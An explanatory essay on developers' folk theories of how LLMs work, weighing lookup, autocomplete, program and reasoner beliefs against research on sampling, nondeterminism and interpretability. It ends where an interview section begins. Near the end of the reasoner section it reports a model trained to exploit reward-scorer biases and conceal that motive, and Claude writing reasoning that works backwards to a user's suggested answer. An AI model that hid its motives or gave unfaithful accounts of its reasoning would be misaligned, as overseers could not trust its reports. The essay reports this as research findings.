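# What developers and technical users believe about how large language models work

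## Folk theories, and how a language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to give probabilities for the next piece of a text. Companies build products around these models, such as chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, editors that suggest the next line of code, and coding agents that edit files and run commands to complete software tasks. Few users of these products know much about how the models work inside, and neither do many of the developers who build on the models, since they access them through another company's interface. They still have to decide whether to check an answer and how much to let an agent do alone, so they rely on some idea of what the machine is doing.

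Researchers call such ideas folk theories or mental models, and they call some of the errors in them misconceptions. These terms have different meanings, though writers often use them interchangeably.

### Folk theory, mental model, misconception

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) used "folk theory" to mean an explanation that members of a social group share and pick up from everyday experience or from one another. Kempton called it a theory because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour. He contrasted it with "institutionalized" theory, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

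Experts can hold folk theories of LLMs alongside institutionalized ones. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, defines folk theories as intuitive, informal explanatory models, often partial and unspoken, and adds that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication. A National Academies report on mental models in computing similarly noted that a person who designed a software system and later used it might end up with two partly separate understandings of it.

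Some folk theories of LLMs began as expert arguments. According to Lin, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with lossy compression. People then repeated the phrases without the arguments and used them as general accounts of what LLMs are. So an engineer who can write out the training objective may still rely on "it's just autocomplete" when busy.

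A mental model is the picture of a particular system that a person uses to predict what it will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished the system itself, the accurate "conceptual model" that a teacher or engineer draws up, the user's mental model, and the scientist's model of that mental model. A user's mental model need not be accurate, and usually isn't, but it has to work well enough to get things done. An interviewer's account of a developer's beliefs is a model of the fourth kind, so it is an inference.

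Norman had watched people do arithmetic on several kinds of calculator, and their mental models of the machines were full of gaps. They mixed up the features of similar machines. They pressed the CLEAR key repeatedly, even on calculators that didn't need clearing, and gave reasons such as "sometimes it doesn't register". One of the machines did need two presses. Extra presses took almost no effort, worked on every machine, and saved users from having to remember which one needed them. Norman called such habits superstitious, but thought this one was a sensible simplification.

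Users build these pictures from what a product shows them. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) called this the "system image", meaning the displays, controls, manual and error messages. The designer's understanding reaches the user only through it. For an LLM, the system image is often a text box, which can look the same whether or not a search engine is behind it.

"Misconception" is the narrowest of the terms. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, use it when a user wrongly believes that a tool offers something it lacks, or fails to notice a critical property of the tool. One can check a misconception against a particular tool on a particular date. A folk theory is looser and more general, and people use it to fill in their mental model of whatever product they are using. It can be wrong about the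 mechanism and still lead people to good choices, and the best worked example of this comes from outside computing.

### Two theories of a thermostat

Kempton chose home heating because nobody has to study thermostats at school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day and so must have some idea of how it works. They do this by turning a single dial, which instruments can record. The study drew on general interviews with 30 Michigan households and eight more detailed interviews with 12 people about warmth and thermostats. It also used Princeton University researchers' hourly records of thermostat settings for 26 families in identical New Jersey townhouses over two years.

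Two theories of the thermostat came out of the interviews. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. The furnace has one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, like the tap on a sink, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster.

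The clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared turning up the dial to "stepping on the gas pedal". In a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air out quickly, then turn it down. A feedback theorist in the same house would set the temperature she wanted and wait. She would expect the thermostat to keep the temperature steady, while Bill thought a person had to do that by finding the setting at which the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out, which gives the person reason to keep adjusting the dial. The New Jersey records contain both patterns. One household moved the dial at about eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening. Another moved it at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, over a range from 61 to 85°F.

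Kempton could not interview those two households, and conceded that a family disagreement over the right temperature would also produce frequent changes to the dial. Behaviour can also make someone look like a feedback theorist when they aren't. Bill sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and waited in the cold, but he did this because turning it up higher felt sinful to him.

He also described himself as "ignorant about the functioning of these devices" within minutes of laying out a complete theory with operating rules. When he remembered that his parents' furnace had switched itself on and off at night, he supposed that some sophisticated thermostats regulate themselves, and kept the valve theory for the rest. Seven months later he reported that he had forgotten the feedback idea and had probably gone back to his old ways. Three people who held the feedback theory told Kempton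 they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the heat to warm the house faster. Kempton thought they failed because they were trying to correct one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory, one that already worked and that the spouse did not know she had.

Two of the 12 people in the closer interviews gave the full valve theory, and at least three more gave parts of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said a cold house would warm up sooner with the thermostat on full. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% said they would turn the thermostat past the target temperature, depending on what the interviewers had asked them just before. From this, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The evidence is thin, and the variation in the students' answers suggests that asking about a belief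 can partly create it.

About the mechanism the valve theorists are wrong. Google, which sells thermostats, tells customers in *Improve energy savings with your Nest thermostat* that with most systems a room reaches 72°F just as fast whether they ask for 72 or 90. *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman's well-known book on design, calls the valve idea an "erroneous folk theory" that wastes considerable energy. Kempton was gentler, because the theory gives its holder a good deal of correct advice:

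- In colder weather, turn the dial up. A strict feedback theorist sees no need, but in many houses draughts and uneven heating do leave some rooms colder.
- On coming into a cold house, set the dial high for a while. The air warms before clothes, walls and furniture do, so a person still feels cold when the thermometer reads 70.
- Turn the dial down at night to save fuel. The saving is real, though it comes from slower heat loss through the walls and not from a narrower valve.

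The better theory can do harm on the last item. One woman told Kempton that her husband, a feedback theorist, insisted that a lower night setting saved nothing, because the furnace would use up the savings reheating the house in the morning. The US Department of Energy lists that belief as a common misconception and says that turning the thermostat back by 7 to 10°F for eight hours a day can save as much as 10% a year on heating and cooling. With a heat pump, turning the thermostat back can cancel the saving, so the device matters here too. The husband was right about how the thermostat switches the furnace but lacked a theory of heat loss. The valve theory leads people to adjust the dial more often, and to waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down. A valve theorist also has to start again to reach the engineer's full account, whereas a feedback theorist only has to add to what she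 already has.

Kempton's follow-up the same year, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, combined interviews with instrument readings from the same homes and described two of seven Michigan houses in detail. In one, a couple explained the furnace almost as an engineer would and kept to a regular daily schedule of thermostat settings. In the other, a woman named Jonelle described a furnace that comes on when the house cools, and Kempton first classified her as a feedback theorist with regular habits. The recordings showed settings anywhere from 50 to 86°F and no daily pattern. In a second interview, while discussing graphs of her settings, she talked about "high heat" at high settings and about preheating an oven. Yet the household used more energy the following year, when someone else took over the thermostat and left it at one slightly higher setting. Kempton acknowledged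 that two houses cannot prove that the theories caused the behaviour.

Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, revisited the question using a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. About half the households behaved as feedback theorists would, a quarter hardly touched the controls, and the rest had their own strategies. The researchers interpreted those strategies as a lack of understanding. Bill's scruples are a reason to be cautious about inferring what people understand from how they behave, and Jonelle's first interview is a reason to be equally cautious about taking their explanations at face value.

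### From training text to an answer

To judge folk theories of LLMs, we need a technical account of how the models work, like the heating engineer's account of heating. The account is easiest to follow with one example question: *How do I remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order?* In current versions of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` does this. A tempting wrong answer is `list(set(items))`, which removes the duplicates but does not preserve the order. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

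A model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English for Claude models, so the question is fewer than 20 tokens long.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a page of the training text contains the correct line of code, and the network, given the text up to `list(`, assigns `dict` a probability of 0.02. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. If the probability later reaches 0.40, the penalty falls to about 0.9. Repeating this over all the text produces what Lin describes as an approximation to the distribution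 of language given its context, and not a table of ready-made completions.

A model at this stage continues documents. Shanahan (2022) writes in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to follow them in human text. Given the Python question, a bare model might well produce an answer, since questions on web pages are often followed by answers, but it might also produce four more questions, as in a forum's index. Early chatbot developers worked around this by placing a hidden, made-up conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI before the user's words, so that an answer became the likely continuation.

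Developers now do most of that work by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also have people rank alternative responses and adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Increasingly, they reward it for solving problems that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. All of these methods change the same weights that pretraining set. Lin stresses this because many people picture fine-tuning as a filter fastened onto an untouched core. After fine-tuning, the model is far more likely to answer the Python question than to produce a list of further questions.

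The model is now in use, with its weights fixed, and has produced the answer as far as `list(`. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Say only three have any real chance of coming next: `dict` with 0.70, `set` with 0.20, and `Ordered`, the start of an older but correct solution, with 0.10. The software around the model then picks one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

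| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dict` | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| `set` | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| `Ordered` | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If 1,000 people ask the same model the same question at temperature 1, about 200 will get an answer that starts towards the wrong solution. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Some models write reasoning text before the answer, which they produce in the same way.

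Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where one might expect identical answers because the model always takes the most likely token. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, notes that starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, the model's interface ignores temperature and related settings.

Everything the model can take into account at once has to fit in its context window. The window holds the question, the conversation so far and any documents the product has added. Cloudflare's definition for developers also counts the reasoning and the response towards the limit. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Opus 5, or about 3.5 million characters by the glossary's ratio. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the next token unless a person or a program puts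 it back.

### The product around the model

People almost always put the Python question to an LLM-based system rather than to a model alone, and the other parts of that system determine much of what happens.

It starts with a system prompt. Mistral AI, a French model developer, describes this as an instruction at the start of a conversation that end users don't see and that takes up room in the context window. An instruction to "answer in one line, for professionals" will shorten the reply. Retrieval software may then search a collection of documents, perhaps the company's own coding guide, and paste the relevant passages in beside the question. Web search does the same with the internet. Neither changes the weights, but the effect can be large. In an older test that Lin cites, retrieval raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by 33% to 49% over the same model without it.

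With code execution, the model can produce text that the surrounding software treats as a request to run a program. Suppose the model samples `set` instead of `dict` and writes `list(set([3, 1, 3, 2]))`. The software runs it, gets `[1, 2, 3]` where the user wanted `[3, 1, 2]`, and adds that output to the context. The probability of `dict` on the next attempt might then rise from 0.70 to 0.97. The user sees a system that tested its answer and corrected it. In a product without code execution, the same model could produce the sentence "I tested this" without having run a test.

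Memory is the component people find hardest to locate. Lin separates what training stored in the weights, what is currently in the context window, and what the product keeps in outside storage, such as logs and user profiles. If a profile records that the user's company still runs Python 2.7, where ordinary dictionaries don't keep their order, and the product inserts that note into the context, then `Ordered` becomes the right continuation and probably the most likely one. The model hasn't learned anything about the user, since the effect disappears when the note is deleted.

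### Beliefs about models and beliefs about products

Many statements about "what the AI does" are therefore true or false only of a particular product. O'Brien and colleagues, who looked for misconceptions in conversation logs, give the example of the Python interpreter that OpenAI released for GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default. Whether a user was right to expect ChatGPT to run her code that year depended on the month, her subscription and a setting. Available tools still differ between models. For example, Anthropic's list of tools that developers can use with Claude Opus 5 does not include web fetch, which works with some other Anthropic models.

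O'Brien and colleagues sort misconceptions into those about specific tools and those about LLMs in general. The first kind includes mistakes about whether the assistant can search the web, which files it can open and whether it keeps working after the user leaves. One of the researchers described a user who read in a chatbot's reply that a task would take several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going. That product had no background process, but the question would have been reasonable with a different product. The second kind concerns the underlying model, so a new product feature would not make these beliefs true. For example, users may assume that an added space in a prompt can make no difference, or that an LLM's explanation of why it wrote some code must accurately describe how it produced the code.

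It is sometimes hard to separate what a model does from what the software around it does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, avoids certain political subjects partly because of its training and partly because of filters in the official app, as Lin reports. A person who blames "the filter" is therefore partly right, but the avoidance that comes from training remains when someone runs the downloaded weights without the app. Likewise, a developer who says that the assistant "looks it up in a database" is wrong about how the weights work but may be accurately describing her employer's retrieval system.

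Four beliefs cover most of what developers and other technical users think about how language models work, and one person may hold several at once. The *lookup belief* is that a model finds its answers in a store of texts or facts. The *autocomplete belief* is that a model only continues text, and that this limits what it can do. The *program belief* is that a model carries out instructions exactly and repeatably, as ordinary software does. The *reasoner belief* is that a model thinks through a problem much as a person does, and that its reasoning text shows how it does so.

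## Four common beliefs compared with the evidence on models

Researchers have tested many of the predictions that follow from these beliefs. Some tests only require running a prompt many times, while others require access to the numbers inside the network.

### Lookup

A developer who thinks a model looks up its answers expects a good answer when the right text is stored and no answer when it isn't. She also expects the wording to be copied from something a person wrote, so she assumes that a line of generated code came from an existing repository.

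Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, which raises questions about privacy and copyright. Lin notes that they do this most with boilerplate and famous passages. In Shanahan's example, a model given "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star". Models probably reproduce common lines of code, such as `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, in the same way. But Lin holds that most output recombines patterns from many sources, though he gives no figure, and recommends asking whether a particular passage is verbatim or close to it.

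A model can do more than repeat text from its training data. Shanahan imagines a prompt of nonsense words in which "brink, brank" is followed by "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" by "spluffy", and which ends with "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck", which the model can produce even if the training data doesn't contain that line.

Stronger evidence comes from inside a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a substitute network whose 30 million components, called features, often stand for recognisable ideas such as "Texas". They used it to identify the features that had probably led to the answer, then checked by turning those features up or down in the original model.

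The researchers found an intermediate Texas step, which would not have been there if the model had merely stored the sentence. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model seems to have both a remembered association and a way to work out the answer.

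The lookup belief also misleads people about missing facts. A database returns nothing when it has no matching record, but Lindsey and colleagues found that declining to answer is a learned behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model responds as an assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names and answerable questions suppress them. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, the model may produce a likely answer whether or not it has the fact.

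The belief comes closest to the truth in products that search, because their software does look things up in a store. PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions about the literature with 85.2% precision in a test that Lin cites. PhD-level experts with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions reached 73.8%. The model still composes the reply, so a user can't assume that a sentence beside a citation repeats what the cited page says.

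### Autocomplete

Lin describes a model's weights as a lossy, biased compression of its training data. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also used compression in his famous description of ChatGPT as "a blurry JPEG of the web," from a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a picture, so it can't reproduce the original exactly. As an analogy for what a model retains, this counts against the lookup belief, but it doesn't imply any limit on what else the model can do.

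"Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They argued that models stitch words together without reference to meaning, but according to Lin this was only one part of a broader critique. "Bullshit generators" also has a technical sense, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true. Even if all three arguments are right, a model might still be good at arithmetic.

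Experts, too, have often argued that LLMs lack mental abilities because of how they work. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge calling an LLM "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comparing such systems to autocomplete and denying that they have models of the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named this way of arguing "justaism". Someone who argues this way expects a model to produce fluent text but not to plan ahead or work anything out.

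Shanahan is right to call next-token prediction an engineering fact about LLMs, but the training objective alone doesn't show what a trained model can do. The objective scores a prediction without specifying how the network makes it. When a training text contains "36+59=95", for example, the penalty is lower if the network gives "95" a high probability after the equals sign. A network could memorise that sum, but there are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and they appear in invoices and tables as well as in arithmetic lessons. A mechanism for addition would lower the penalty on all of them, and training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty.

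Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, gives an early example of such machinery. Networks that had seen only lists of moves in a board game developed an internal record of the position after each turn. Bowman also reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a key overall measure, success at next-token prediction, by extrapolating from small models that took about 0.1% of the resources. But developers mostly could not predict which skills a new model would have. GPT-3 had been public for months before people discovered that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Knowing how well a model predicts the next token is therefore not enough to know what it can do.

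Rhyme is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, since a poet who chooses one word at a time may reach the end of a line with no rhyme available. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. The researchers then planted either "rabbit" or "green" as the ending in a random sample of 25 poems. With "green" planted, a verse that began with the moon's gentle light continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across the sample, the model ended the line with the planted word 70% of the time.

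The model added 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the last digits, with a memorised entry for 6 and 9 that gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. So the model does contain a kind of lookup table, but the table holds one-digit sums, and the model also uses it in places that few people would think of as arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

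Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half the poems. They call their cases existence proofs. The cases refute the belief that a next-token predictor can't plan, but they don't show how often one does.

Some people hold a belief related to the autocomplete one, that a model can only give them "the average of the internet". Lin replies that this confuses the distribution a model has learned with the samples a product draws from it. Prose is often bland because a company chose a low temperature and a cautious system prompt. Developers can also generate many candidates and keep the best. AlphaEvolve, a system that has an LLM propose solutions and then scores them automatically, matched the best known results on most of 67 mathematical problems and beat them on several.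 In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Program

Software developers have good reason to expect the same input to produce the same output, and to expect an instruction to be followed every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM engineering practices that depend on the first expectation, such as regression suites (tests rerun to see whether anything has broken) and using one model to grade another's answers.

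Developers who call models deterministic have a point about the underlying computation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the output is fixed once the weights, context, sampling method, random numbers and details of the arithmetic are fixed. Sampling doesn't need true randomness, because the software uses a pseudo-random generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. So it is also a mistake to call models inherently random. But a developer who uses a model through another company's API controls only some of those conditions.

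Answers vary even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Many engineers thought this was because computers round their arithmetic and graphics chips do many sums at once, so the order in which the sums happen to finish changes the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines, tested this explanation and concluded that it is wrong about the cause. The software developer Willison (2025) found the argument convincing.

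Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, 1,230 plus 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. But when Thinking Machines ran the same multiplication on a graphics chip 1,000 times, it got identical results every time, which is hard to explain if results differ because of the order in which parallel calculations finish. The result did change when it multiplied a row of numbers alone and then as part of a larger batch.

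A server handles many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions, and so how it rounds the results, which means one user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. The effect on the scores is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different token.

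Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version.

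Like batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips are hidden conditions that can affect a model's output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Whether a model says Feynman was born in Queens or in New York City makes little difference to a reader, but the same kind of variation matters more in an agent. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another, so a change of a few tokens changes the list of customers.

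The belief that a model will reliably follow instructions is wrong for a different reason. An instruction is more text in the context, and it works by changing the probabilities of what comes next. Hydari and Iqbal give the hypothetical example of a customer-service agent choosing its next action. At temperature 1, the agent has a 63.7% probability of looking up the order, 20.2% of passing the case to a person, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of denying the request.

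To extend their example, suppose the company adds "Never deny a request" to the system prompt, and this lowers the model's raw score for denying from −1 to −4. The software converts scores to probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the probability of a denial drops to about 0.1%. This formula never gives exactly zero, however low the score. Over 100,000 such choices, the agent would still deny about 100 requests.

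A lower temperature shrinks the chance further, but it doesn't turn the instruction into a rule, because the scores depend on everything in the context. A long refund policy full of exclusions might give denial the highest score, and temperature zero would then select it every time. The software around the model can enforce a rule, for instance by withholding the tool for denying requests or by rejecting calls to it. That software is an ordinary program, so the program belief is true of it.

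Training can make a model follow instructions far more reliably. But Bowman concluded in 2023 that neither prompting nor either kind of further training could guarantee appropriate behaviour in every plausible situation, and companies have since had agents go against explicit instructions. A developer also can't fix a model by correcting a faulty line of code. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that people don't program these models directly, and that the models learn their own strategies in training.

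### Reasoner

Some expectations that follow from the reasoner belief are correct. Getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin took multi-step reasoning, which the model did internally without writing out the steps. Models also do better on hard problems when they write out the steps, which become part of the context and so influence the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

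People go wrong when they treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers had traced a different one in the model. They think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, which describe how people add.

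The researchers then tested written reasoning by giving the model math problems, some with a suggested answer. When a problem needed only the square root of 64, the model worked out 8 whatever the user had suggested, and reached the right result. Another problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which is much harder to work out without a calculator. Without a suggestion, the model wrote down a value, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation behind it, though they say their method might have missed one. In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives the user's answer.

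The model had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new number. One reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared this to how the model writes a rhyming couplet, since in both cases it chooses the ending first and then finds a way to get there.

A model can also fail to disclose an influence that is present in almost everything it writes. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that another team had trained to cater to the supposed biases of the automatic scorers used in training, including a bias towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team had also penalised the model for mentioning this motive, and it hid the motive when people asked. A feature representing the scorers' biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only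 1 of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing features of this kind cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. Because the team trained this model to conceal its motive, the result shows only that such concealment is possible.

These experiments used two models and a handful of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine example somewhat artificial. The experiments don't measure what share of reasoning text is misleading. The square-root case shows that some of it is accurate, but a reader who sees only the text has no sure way to tell which parts are. Running the prompt again doesn't solve this problem. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two different chains of reasoning may simply be two samples rather than two routes that the network explored.

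Reasoning text can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, because a reader can still check whether the steps are sound. Shanahan trusts a theorem prover because its computation follows the structure of logic. He thought that fully trusting an LLM's unaided arguments would require reverse-engineering the model and finding a mechanism that does the same. A proof in Lean doesn't require this, because readers can rely on the proof checker however the model found the proof. Passing good tests provides similar but weaker assurance for code.

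Most reasoning text is neither a proof nor a program. If such text mentions an answer the user suggested, the suggestion may have influenced the result, but it may also have determined the result without being mentioned. A developer can test for this without access to the inside of the network by changing the suggestion and running the prompt again, repeating the test several times because answers vary anyway.

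### Lin's taxonomy of misconceptions

Lin's taxonomy of errors like these covers six misconceptions and rests on four distinctions. These are between the training objective and the deployed system; between the distribution a model has learned and any particular sample from it; between information in the weights, in the context and in outside storage; and between competence at tasks and agency. Each misconception starts from something true but blurs at least one of these distinctions.

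| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete, or parrots | Pretraining rewards next-token prediction | Training objective and deployed system |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits a distribution over continuations | Distribution and sample |
| LLMs just memorise their training data | Models repeat some passages verbatim | Weights, context and outside storage |
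| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, but products may add storage | Weights, context and outside storage |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Training and filters added at deployment |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Competence and agency |

The program belief has no separate row, although the distinction between distribution and sample covers part of it. Lin mainly addresses people who dismiss LLMs or humanise them, and a developer who treats a model like any other function call does neither.

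The distinctions help in interpreting test results. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments. These doctors reached 82–85% accuracy, against 75% with conventional resources. The trials don't give a single measure of how good the AI is at diagnosis, because the results depended on how the doctors and the model worked together.

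Lin also applies the taxonomy to publishers' AI policies as they stood on 1 April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that LLMs can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin classes this warning with the parrot misconception because it ignores what tools and checking can add. The APS and the publisher SAGE also warn authors about reproduced text, which in Lin's view reinforces the belief that a model is a lookup table and draws attention away from uncredited paraphrase. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running an AI will probably have access to what they enter, although products differ in what they store. SAGE and the APS state that AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin found no policy that treats fine-tuning as a removable filter.

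This is a conceptual argument. Lin did not ask the people who wrote the policies what they believe, and their warnings can be accurate whatever theory they hold. Models do sometimes produce plausible nonsense and copied passages, and a publisher can say so without believing that models do nothing else. It is also unclear whether better wording would achieve much. In one analysis that Lin cites, roughly 70% of journals had adopted an AI policy, and researchers could detect no difference in AI-assisted writing between those journals and the rest.

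### The case for plain descriptions

The 80 answers about Feynman and the made-up account of addition would be much less surprising to someone who thinks of a model as software that produces likely text than to someone who thinks of it as a colleague. The software description also gives a developer a reason to run a test more than once, and to put a hard limit in code instead of in the prompt. It misleads her only when she uses it to decide what the model can't do.

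Shanahan advises researchers and developers to remind themselves repeatedly of how LLMs work, and to be clear whether they are talking about a bare model or a whole product. It is harmless to say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, because nobody takes the words literally. LLMs are so capable that people more easily forget they are speaking loosely. Shanahan therefore recommends care with words such as "believes" and "thinks", both in scientific papers and when talking to policymakers and the media. This advice leaves open whether those words might apply to some future system.

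Shanahan's reasoning for it starts with an example in which Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob wants to inform her, and if she doubted him he could look at a map. A simple chatbot gives the same answer because "Burundi" is a likely continuation. Shanahan argues that knowing a word is likely to come next differs from knowing a fact. If the two were the same, anyone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would "know that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

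Bowman collected contrary evidence that models can distinguish common misconceptions from true facts, and that their internal states often contain well-calibrated estimates of how likely a claim is to be true. Shanahan had already considered this kind of objection and answered that, whatever mechanisms training produces, the bare model cannot check its words against the world. That answer is weaker for whole products. Shanahan accepted that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a system that regularly consults outside sources and corrects itself. An agent that searches the web and runs its own tests is much closer to that than the simple question-answering bot in the example.

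Shevlin argues that we can't conclude a model has no mental states just because we can describe its mechanism. Scientists can describe the human brain as an information processor too, and few of them conclude that people have no beliefs. The language of beliefs and goals also has a practical argument in its favour, since thinking of ChatGPT as a helpful and honest assistant is a good way to predict what it will say. But Shevlin grants the sceptics that some mental concepts depend on how a system works inside. People with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery, can do well at tasks such as rotating objects in the mind, and we say that they do this without imagery rather than with another kind of it. For concepts like imagery, facts about the mechanism can rule out a claim about a model, however well it performs.

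The sceptics have good reason to distrust what models say about themselves. A model trained on human writing would talk about feelings and intentions whether or not it had any, so Shevlin treats such talk as poor evidence. Some of it is plainly false. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

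## Interviews and focus groups: how people explain these systems

Researchers have mostly studied these beliefs by asking people about them. The answers seldom fit neatly into one of the four beliefs. People compare AI to a search engine, a dictionary, an intern or a parrot, and some combine these comparisons.

### A tool or a teammate

JetBrains makes programming software, including AI assistants. In spring 2024, its researchers interviewed programmers about the AI tools in their code editors and asked each one to define AI. Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025) later re-examined these definitions in *AI in Software Engineering*.

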